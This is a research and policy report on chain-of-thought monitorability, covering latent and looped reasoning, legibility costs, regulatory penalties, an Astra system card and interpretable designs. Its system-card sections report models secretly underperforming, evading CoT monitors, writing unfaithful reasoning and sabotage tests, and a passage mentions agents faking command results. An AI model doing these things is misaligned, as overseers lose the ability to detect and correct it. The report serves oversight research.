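The best-known way around the bottleneck is Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024. Normally a model turns its final internal state into a token, then takes a list of numbers representing that token as its next input. Coconut skips the token and feeds the internal state back in directly. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", a marker switches the model back to words and it writes its answer.

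The model has to learn this gradually. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, started with ordinary written solutions. They replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts and trained the model to continue from there. Then they replaced the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One test used school mathematics problems. In another, called ProsQA, the model had to work out which of two conclusions followed from a set of interlinked, invented facts, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus".

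| Method | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's gradual training, but no continuous thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Answering at once, with ordinary training | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

In mathematics, continuous thoughts achieved about two-thirds of the accuracy gain from written reasoning, and the model generated 8 tokens per problem instead of 25. On ProsQA, Coconut easily beat written reasoning. Forcing the model to switch back to words early showed that it had been weighing several options at once. In one case, the option it rated highest after the first thought was a dead end, but after the second thought it rated a different branch highest.

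The ProsQA result is weaker evidence for latent reasoning than it looks. A model with the same gradual training but no continuous thoughts scored 95.5%, so nearly all the improvement came from the training. Coconut also had to learn from written reasoning, and when trained without it did no better than a model that answered immediately.

### Running the same layers again

A recurrent-depth model still writes in words but does more computation before each one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters, or adjustable values. Its first two layers turn the text into internal numbers. The next four layers run repeatedly as a block, each time taking in the block's previous output and the output of the first two layers. The last two layers then choose the next token. The model has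 only eight layers, but with 32 loops each token passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers.

On school mathematics, Huginn scored 42% with 32 loops and 0% with one, even though it could write out its working in both cases. Easier tasks needed fewer loops, and about eight were enough on a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model scored 10% in mathematics, while a version without loops trained on the same data scored 2%. The gap was proportionally smaller on simple science questions, where the looped model scored 81% and the other 73%.

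But the looped model used far more computation. Training it took nearly as much per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on five times as many tokens, so its total training computation was about the same as Huginn's. OLMo 2 scored 66% on the same mathematics test. Its better training data explains part of the gap, but a developer with a fixed budget would have had little reason to choose Huginn's design.

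Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of repeated passes by training 116 small models that ran a shared block one, two, four or eight times. They adjusted the size of the block so that every token went through 20 layers in total. Running a block r times was equivalent to having about r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes are therefore equivalent to 1.9 blocks but use as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

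But the exponent rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues gave the model several parallel channels for carrying information between loops. An exponent of 1 would mean that looping didn't reduce quality for the same amount of computation. They measured how well models predict text, and earlier comparisons they cite found that looped models do relatively better on reasoning tests than on recalling facts.

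### A larger looped model catches up

In July 2026, a looped model did outperform an ordinary one at a larger scale. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, trained Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion of them for each token. They compared it with an ordinary model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Loopie performed worse at first, overtook the larger model after about 600 billion tokens of training, and was still ahead when the comparison ended at 800 billion.

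This seems to contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, but they matched the amount of computation, while Gao and colleagues matched the time per training step. Loopie stores fewer layers, which saves memory, so each chip can process twice as much text at once and waste less of its capacity. Loopie could therefore do about 42% more computation per token in the same time. Developers pay for chips by the hour, so Gao's comparison is closer to the actual cost, although a company that already uses its chips more efficiently might gain less.

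Loopie runs each of its 27 layers only twice, so a token passes through 54 layers, compared with 48 in the ordinary model. This is the most important detail for monitoring, because it gives Loopie only about an eighth more room for step-by-step work between one word and the next. Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because more loops added much less. They then trained Loopie to write out its reasoning like any other reasoning model. A developer could have Loopie's savings and keep a chain of thought that the model needs for hard problems.

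### Why the switch hasn't happened

Models that do without written reasoning are much harder to train. During training, an ordinary model can process every word on a page of human writing at once, because the whole page already exists. Coconut has to finish each continuous thought before it can start the next, so a problem with six thoughts takes seven passes in sequence. Recurrent depth mostly avoids this, since the loops for one word can start before the loops for the previous word finish. That is probably one reason looped models have grown to billions of parameters, while *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of Coconut and a similar method, used models with at most 4 billion.

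Looping also has difficulties. Geiping and colleagues had two training runs fail before one worked. In the first, the model ended up with the same internal state for every word in a text, and in the second it learned to ignore the loops. To save memory, developers often adjust a looped model using only its last few loops. *Parcae* (2026) found that with this shortcut, training with more than eight loops could produce a worse model than training with eight. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the benefit of adding loops after training as unreliable.

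Loops also slow the model down, because each one must finish before the next begins. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that memory use grows too, because standard software stores a separate set of working data for every loop. Geiping and colleagues had found a partial remedy, which was to have Huginn overwrite old loops' data and keep only four sets. Huginn did no worse on a test of conversation.

Text also lets models learn from the many proofs, arguments and worked examples that people have put on the internet, while no such collection of internal states exists. Developers use readable reasoning to see why a model ignored an instruction and to build filters against misuse. These benefits partly offset the drawbacks of keeping reasoning readable, and for some products they may outweigh them.

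Models that reason in internal states instead of text have become easier to train with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of tokens that led to success, but an internal state doesn't come with a probability to raise. Turing Post's *What if AI stops thinking in words?* describes four methods from 2026 that work around this problem. The gains were small in at least one case, where accuracy rose from 27.3% to 29.0%. As of July, no leading company had released a model that reasons mainly in internal states or announced plans to.

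That still appears to be true in December. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth but still writes a chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language article *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. By contrast, Huginn's 32 loops multiplied its depth by more than 16.

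Some latent methods would also hide less of the reasoning than others. Soft Thinking, for example, blends several possible tokens at each step instead of choosing one. Turing Post reports that this cut token use by up to 22.4% and that people could still read the result. If a blend is 70% "left" and 30% "right", a monitor can at least see both words.

### The price of reasoning that is easy to check

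Even if a model reasons only in text, making it easier to monitor can raise the cost of running it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the model's size, so a model a quarter as large that writes six times as many tokens costs about 50% more to run. The user may also wait longer for an answer.

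Training a model to write reasoning that others can check may make it less accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that a model rewarded only for correct answers to school mathematics problems wrote solutions that people struggled to check in a limited time. They then trained the model against a smaller verifier model. The larger model had to write either correct solutions that the verifier would accept or wrong ones that would fool it, while the verifier learned to tell them apart. This training also made the correct solutions easier for people to check. But the model solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% when trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax".

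Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found an even larger gap when they tried a similar method on an older, weaker model. Its accuracy was 22.3% with the method and 57.0% without it. They then had one model solve the problem in whatever way worked best and a second rewrite the solution in a form that was easy to check. This raised accuracy to 56.9%, almost closing the gap.

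The second model's text would be much less useful to an investigator than to a student. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the original, which happened 99.8% of the time, but the translation didn't have to follow the same steps. It is a post-hoc explanation, so if the solver had copied its answer from a hint, the translator could still have supplied a tidy calculation. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

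These accuracy losses would matter if a law required reasoning that reads like a proof. They are much less relevant to a law that only required developers to keep the chains of thought their models already produce, which Emmons and colleagues found to be mostly legible without such training.

### Why a company may not pay the tax alone

A company that wants every developer to keep its models' reasoning readable may still hesitate to go first. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept monitorable designs, but each fears losing business to a rival that doesn't.

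Suppose two companies each make $1 billion a year in profit with readable models. A company that switched to an opaque design would save $100 million in running costs and take $400 million in profit from its rival. But every opaque model would also cost each company an expected $100 million, because accidents put customers off AI in general. The table shows their profits with these made-up numbers.

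| | B stays readable | B goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A: $1,000m, B: $1,000m | A: $500m, B: $1,400m |
| A goes opaque | A: $1,400m, B: $500m | A: $900m, B: $900m |

Whatever B does, A makes $400 million more by going opaque. B faces the same choice, so both switch and end up with $900 million each, less than if neither had switched. A penalty of more than $400 million on opaque models would stop this, and if it worked, nobody would have to pay it. The penalty has to be more than four times the direct cost of readable reasoning because it must also offset the profit from taking a rival's customers.

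Under a voluntary agreement, each company would still be tempted by that $400 million, so each would want proof that the other was complying. Delaney and colleagues propose ways to verify compliance, which they think could support voluntary agreements and national or international laws. A national law also has to apply to foreign competitors. The EU's product directive covers those competitors' products when they are sold in Europe, but a European company could still lose customers elsewhere to a rival with an opaque model.

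### How the case for law depends on the tax

Delaney and colleagues argue that the right remedy depends on how the cost to developers compares with the benefit to society. To apply this to a penalty, suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and spends $10 billion a year running its models.

If an opaque design would cut running costs by 0.5%, keeping the reasoning readable costs $50 million a year. In the earlier worked example, the presumption made a company willing to accept a cost of up to $65 million when monitoring halved the harm. A modest rule could therefore work, as one did with lenders, and a mistaken rule would do little damage. A law might not be necessary, because at this cost companies might keep reasoning readable to honor a public promise or because they decide it pays for itself.

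If opaque reasoning would save 5%, keeping reasoning readable costs the company $500 million a year, before counting any customers it would lose. Promises and the presumption in the example would probably both fail. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for this company, which would be enough only if the company expected to pay it nearly every year. If monitoring prevents more than $500 million of harm a year, the case for a law is strongest at this level of saving, because companies won't protect readable reasoning by themselves and society can still afford it.

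If latent reasoning halved the cost, keeping reasoning in readable text would cost an extra $5 billion a year, far more than any of these penalties. Only exclusion from a very large market would outweigh that, and a government that imposed such a ban would deny its citizens much cheaper or better AI. It would also need other countries to impose the same ban. If the ban held for a few years and then collapsed, the result could be dangerous, because developers could suddenly apply all their computing power to latent reasoning.

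The public evidence puts today's tax near the bottom of this range. On school mathematics, Coconut was less accurate than written reasoning, and Loopie's savings don't require a developer to give up the chain of thought. The estimate could be too low, because companies don't publish all their experiments and researchers have done little testing of latent reasoning in large models. The tax could also change quickly, as the jump in Schwethelm's exponent from 0.46 to 0.65 suggests.

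The disadvantage of keeping reasoning in readable text depends partly on what developers choose to research. A company that expects to pay a penalty for an opaque model has less reason to spend years making latent reasoning work. A penalty introduced while the disadvantage is small might therefore help to keep it small, but the penalty would have little effect on laboratories that don't sell in the countries that adopt it.

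## Why are newer models harder to monitor, and could law reverse it?

A model can become harder to monitor even if its developer keeps its reasoning in text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still writes a chain of thought, but it gives monitors less information than the chain of thought of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a legal penalty could have prevented this decline depends on its cause, which researchers have debated since September 2026.

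### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before it writes each word. The site's source was an anonymous person who knew about Astra's development. Safety researchers had long feared that companies would move towards "neuralese", long chains of reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

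Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, from 2023, could make little progress on a hard problem without writing out intermediate steps, so a model at most twice as deep should still need to do so. For example, if GPT-4 could do three of the fifteen steps in the halving-and-tripling puzzle without writing them out, a model twice as deep might do six.

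Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used recurrence, and some researchers remained worried. They wanted a norm that no company would trade away any monitorability for performance. Outsiders also couldn't check the number. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

OpenAI then released the model, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that monitorability had fallen. Constantin pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report such declines, as OpenAI did at length. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests suggested that Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for instance, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But fewer flags are weaker evidence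 of good behaviour when the model is also harder to monitor.

### What the system card reported

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors, scored as in OpenAI's earlier evaluations. One is given only the CoT, one only actions and outputs, and one everything. For most reasoning lengths, the CoT-only monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol. So did the monitor given everything, which is the kind OpenAI uses in practice.

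The monitor with access to only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement was real, because on two tests Astra's final answers more often disclosed what had influenced them. On another test, Astra scored better only because it hid a leak of confidential figures less effectively than Sol did.

Most of the fall in the CoT-only score came from Astra writing shorter CoTs, which were sometimes almost empty and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer CoTs of similar length, but on two others it didn't. In one of those two, the model answered a medical question after seeing the patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its CoT gave what looked like an independent medical reason, so a doctor reading it would have no cause to suspect the opinion's influence.

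OpenAI also told the models to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI told them to avoid detection as well, a CoT monitor caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's everyday monitoring system, which screens everything, caught almost none of these deliberate mistakes from either model, probably because they look the same as honest ones on a multiple-choice test. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed in secret. This is a serious problem for any regulator that uses such tests to decide whether a model is dangerous.

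Sabotage was much easier to catch. OpenAI asked Astra to damage a copy of the company's own systems while doing an ordinary programming job, and a specialised monitor with access to everything almost always detected it. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system sometimes didn't rate the sabotage as urgent enough to alert the security team.

Astra also couldn't hide long reasoning. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. The monitor that saw everything detected the secret work every time. This supports the argument that a model doing a hard task leaves written evidence. But most steps in a long task may be harmless, and a monitor could miss the harmful part if the model can work it out without writing.

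OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do, which may differ from what it tends to do. One test came closer to measuring that tendency. Researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor would read its CoT, but didn't ask it to hide anything. The CoT monitor caught fewer attacks than when the researchers didn't mention monitoring. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

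### Control over the chain of thought

Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had reported much more reassuring results. It introduced a test of CoT controllability, meaning how well a model can shape its reasoning text when told to. Each of the test's more than 13,000 tasks pairs an ordinary question with a rule about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The 13 models tested in March followed the rule between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model noted in its CoT that it was breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. A model with so little control would presumably also struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

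OpenAI said at the time that it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. In September, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of CoTs between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. In one example, the rule was to alternate capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation. Astra, Sol and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking all got the right answer, but only Astra followed the rule.

The system card includes results from separate tests of Astra by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. UK AISI also measured no-CoT capability as a "time horizon", using mathematics competition problems. A model with a ten-minute horizon can solve, answering immediately, about half of the problems that take a person ten minutes.

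| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT controllability, OpenAI (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| CoT controllability, UK AISI | not given | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon, UK AISI | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Sol's controllability score depends heavily on which of the two tests is used. If a law set a maximum of, say, 30%, Sol would pass on one test and fail on the other. Astra shows much more control than Sol on both tests. UK AISI found that control still dropped sharply over longer stretches of reasoning.

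The time horizon is less certain. UK AISI warned that Astra's figure may be inflated by contamination, where the training data includes some of the test problems or their answers. The institute also had little time and didn't test whether Astra could get past a monitor. It found Astra's reasoning mostly understandable, but more compressed than Sol's and with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

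In May 2026, UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. In its pre-release tests of frontier models, the institute then tracked the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) sets these results beside similar reports from others. Astra therefore seems to be part of a wider trend, even if its own drop was unusually large.

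### Does greater capability explain the drop?

According to OpenAI, newer models are harder to monitor mostly because smarter models need to write less and can control more of what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. OpenAI calls both imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could hide its reasoning might never do so, but it would still score as less monitorable on these measures.

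The study found that no-CoT capability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model has been trained to predict text but has had no further training, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 4 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. The link makes sense because a text may give the answer to a sum without the working, and to predict that answer, the model has to do the sum without writing out the steps.

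draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the same link. If it holds, developers make their models harder to monitor simply by doing what they have always done, which is to train better predictors of text. OpenAI expects CoT monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

There are good reasons to doubt that capability is the full explanation. One is that Astra's design also changed. The November study found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT capability, so recurrent depth could account for part of the longer time horizon. OpenAI said in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architecture didn't explain the rise in controllability, but that statement doesn't cover no-CoT capability.

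The controllability results fit the capability explanation less well. In March, OpenAI found that larger models had somewhat more control but that reinforcement learning reduced it. One open model's score fell more than tenfold during training. Astra's control, however, rose during reinforcement learning. The November study links higher controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, and a developer can change how it uses both. OpenAI was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's CoT, for example by rewarding certain kinds of reasoning text. But training on final answers can also change the reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues warned.

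OpenAI also reports that controllability and no-CoT capability rose together, but this is weak evidence that one explains the other. Newer models are better at most things and differ from older ones in data, training and design, so many pairs of measurements would rise together.

A developer could test the capability explanation by checking whether a new model fits the trend set by its predecessors. Suppose each 5% fall in perplexity doubled the no-CoT time horizon in earlier models, and Astra's perplexity was 10% lower than Sol's. We would expect Astra's horizon to be about 14 minutes, which is Sol's 3.6 minutes doubled twice. If the true figure were 30.9 minutes, something else would have to explain the remaining factor of two. Those numbers are invented, but according to draganover, OpenAI has published the real relationship, and every other frontier developer should do the same.

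On current evidence, gains in general capability probably explain much of the rise in what models can do without a chain of thought. They explain the jump in controllability less convincingly, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause of that jump when it released the model.

### Which causes could a penalty reach?

A penalty works by making a company choose differently, so it can affect only causes that the company controls.

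| Possible cause | Can the developer avoid it? | What a penalty could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent depth or a similar design | Yes | Keep models shallow |
| Training directly on the CoT | Yes | Discourage it, or encourage it if the law judges what the text says |
| Model-generated training data | Yes, at a cost | Make filtering or replacing the data worthwhile |
| Reinforcement learning | Partly | Favour methods that keep the reasoning informative |
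| Better prediction of text | Only by building a weaker model | Hold back capability or pay for other oversight |

Architecture is the easiest target for a legal penalty because a company chooses it deliberately and can state its model's depth as a number. A penalty on depth might stop a developer from increasing from two loops to thirty. But it would have done little to make Astra easier to monitor if OpenAI is right that the design had only a small effect on monitorability.

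Developers also choose their training data and whether to use reinforcement learning, but they would lose a lot by giving these up. Reinforcement learning taught models to reason well. A penalty would be more useful if it led developers to look for versions of this training that do less damage to monitorability. OpenAI says it is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future models, and a company facing a penalty would have more reason to fund that work.

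*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) offers some evidence that this could succeed. The method adds a training stage that rewards a model when its CoT carries information about its output. Suppose a reader thinks the model is equally likely to grant or refuse a request, but can predict the answer with 90% confidence after reading the CoT. The CoT has then supplied about half a bit of information, out of a possible one bit. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one.

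The researchers tried this on three models whose CoTs had become less monitorable, for example because training had compressed them, and monitorability improved in all three. But the reward might miss some kinds of unfaithfulness. If a model follows a hint and writes a tidy derivation of the hinted answer, the CoT predicts the answer perfectly without mentioning the hint. The result also doesn't show that the method would work on a model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning, because these three models had lost monitorability through specific kinds of training.

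Better pretraining reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning, and no penalty can restore that need without making the model weaker. But the system card attributes Astra's lower scores to a reduced tendency to write as well as a reduced need, and a developer may be able to restore the tendency by paying for more text. Suppose the developer from the previous section, which spends $10 billion a year running its models, spends half of that on written reasoning. Doubling the length of every CoT would cost another $5 billion a year. Doubling it only for the riskiest 2% of the work would cost $100 million a year, well below the AI Act's maximum fine of $600 million for that company.

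The extra text would have to be informative, though. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning more monitorable on one test, the monitor did no better. A law that only required longer CoTs might produce padding.

A developer can also decide which modes to sell. OpenAI can run Astra with its reasoning switched off, which leaves a monitor only the actions to check, but it has no current plans to offer customers that option. A penalty could give its competitors a reason not to sell such a mode either.

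Newer models are harder to monitor partly because outside testers have limited access to their reasoning. Those who used Astra through OpenAI's ordinary interface saw summaries of its reasoning instead of the raw text, and UK AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that also tested Astra, had access to Astra's CoT for two days but no access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. A law could fix this by requiring access, without any change to the model.

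### If capability is the cause

Suppose a company can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a more capable model, and the model is harder to monitor only because it is more capable. A $90 million penalty won't stop the release. The company will pay it and pass on as much of the cost as it can to its customers.

The penalty could still lead companies to buy other kinds of oversight if the law gives credit for them. In the earlier example, the presumption against opaque systems left a company with $90 million in expected damages. If a monitor that didn't depend on the CoT cost $40 million and halved the number of accidents, the company would buy it, because its total cost would fall to $85 million. A flat $90 million fine for unreadable reasoning wouldn't have this effect, since the company would owe the same fine with or without the monitor.

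UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of actions, outputs and other evidence, so a law that used this definition would allow substitutes for a readable chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. This monitoring helps most against destructive acts, which are visible in what the model does, and much less against secret underperformance, for which the CoT was the best evidence.

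Other methods examine the network's internals. According to *Loss of Oversight*, some companies are starting to use linear probes, simple formulas that detect a particular pattern in a model's internal numbers. More advanced tools help with experimental audits but aren't ready for broad safety-critical use. Researchers are also training models to confess to misconduct. Most of that work is at an early stage, though many of the experts behind the report thought it could become central to oversight with enough effort. A penalty might speed up this research, but it couldn't guarantee a working substitute by the time the next model arrives.

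OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. California would have trouble enforcing this promise under SB 53, because OpenAI made it in a system card instead of a safety framework and hasn't said what the limit is.

The remaining option is to hold back the model. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce our ability to scrutinise AI. If capability itself causes the decline and no other form of oversight works well enough, that principle requires delaying more capable models. The monitorability tax would then include everything the developer could have earned from the better model, and a penalty would have to exceed that sum to change the developer's decision.

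## Could modular or interpretable components meet a legal demand instead?

A developer that can't keep its model's chain of thought informative could try to avoid an opacity penalty by using interpretable components or a modular design. Neither approach relies on the model needing to write out its reasoning, so gains in capability wouldn't weaken either one the way they weaken chain-of-thought monitoring.

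### Simple models for serious decisions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the black box would itself be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. On many datasets, a large number of models perform about equally well, and Rudin expects at least one of them to be interpretable. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box when an interpretable model performs as well.

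The standard example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which COMPAS did no better than a model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, which a defendant could check for errors. But both models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so the data may have contained little for a complex model to find. The evidence from lending is also mixed. Koklev's constraints cost large lenders almost nothing, while Blattner and colleagues found that complex models could outperform fully transparent ones.

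Rudin's argument works best for data in tables, where each column already means something. A language model's input is text, and the meaning of a word such as "discharge" depends on whether the text is about a hospital, an army or a battery. Nobody has written a readable formula that can handle this, and no interpretable model performs as well as GPT-6 Astra. A law that copied Rudin's rule would therefore not restrict frontier developers until someone built an interpretable model that performed as well as theirs, which would give them a reason not to build one.

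### Language models with readable parts

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to so many others that tracing a single decision can mean following millions of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI with far fewer connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights, the numbers that determine the strength of each connection, and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

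The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they froze as much of the network as they could while the model still performed well. The unfrozen part was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. The part of the model that did this had only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quoted text, the model used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to produce the matching one.

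In another task, the model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers saw that it averaged its signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers found this failure by studying the mechanism, which is what a safety investigator would want to be able to do with a readable system.

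But the researchers call such models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities. They found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Loopie has 20 billion. Interpreting each circuit by hand also took a researcher about a day, for a task much simpler than choosing a dose of insulin. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the surviving weights could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

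The company Guide Labs has built a much larger interpretable model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe placing a layer of concepts that people can understand between the main network and the final step that chooses a word. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they extracted more than 33,000 from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

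The final step adds up each concept's contribution to a word's score. Suppose the model is answering a question about a medicine and might write "daily". That word could get 2.0 points from the concept "antibiotics", 1.5 from "dosing schedules" and 0.5 from an unlabelled part of the layer, for a total of 4.0. The score is exactly this sum, so the list of contributions fully accounts for the last step, and an operator can turn a concept down to see what changes. However, an ordinary network still determines how strongly each concept applies, and the list doesn't show how.

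Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Less training also lowers scores, so this comparison doesn't show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance. To isolate its effect, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the layer across a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale, and larger models routed more of their predictions through the labelled concepts. If the trend continued, the monitorability tax on a frontier model of this kind would be small, but the evidence comes from the design's own developer and covers models only up to 8 billion parameters.

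According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), models perform worse when all information has to pass through named concepts, so some designers add an unlabelled path alongside them. A developer could advertise the named concepts while most of the information took the unlabelled path. A law would also have to address this, and a regulator would need to measure how much information took each path.

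### Readable messages between opaque parts

Suppose the developer of an insulin pump splits the work among three components. A neural network estimates the grams of carbohydrate in a photograph of the patient's lunch, a formula divides the estimate by ten to get the dose in units, and a safety check blocks any dose above 20 units. The lunch contains 20 grams, so the right dose is 2 units, but the pump delivers 8.

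The log shows that the network passed on "80 g". The formula correctly converted this to 8 units, and the check worked as designed, so the error came from the network's reading of the photograph. Nobody may ever learn why the network gave that figure. But the patient's lawyer knows which component failed, and can ask whether the developer tested it properly and whether a limit of 20 units was too high for this patient.

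This message is better evidence than a chain of thought, because the formula received nothing except "80 g" and must have used it, while a model can base its answer on something it never wrote in its chain of thought. The advantage is smaller when both components are language models, since they could give ordinary words private meanings, especially if the developer trains them together. Readable records can also be false. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote messages people could read, but some of the agents faked the results of their commands.

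How a developer divides the work matters more than the number of components. If one network reads the photograph, calculates the dose and sends "8 units" to a second component that only operates the pump, an investigator learns almost nothing from the message. Kim and Lee's pair of models has the same weakness, because one model solves the whole problem and the other rewrites the answer. Regulators could specify useful divisions for an insulin pump but would struggle to do so for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list its tasks in advance.

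Splitting a task can also make a system less accurate, because information can be lost between components. The network might have rated 20 grams and 80 grams about equally likely, but the message could hold only one number. A developer can add a measure of confidence to the message, but this will rarely cover everything the next component might need.

When language models send each other messages, generating the messages costs money. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that its cooperating agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. The cooperating agents also did much better research than the single agent, so the extra tokens can't all be attributed to keeping messages readable.

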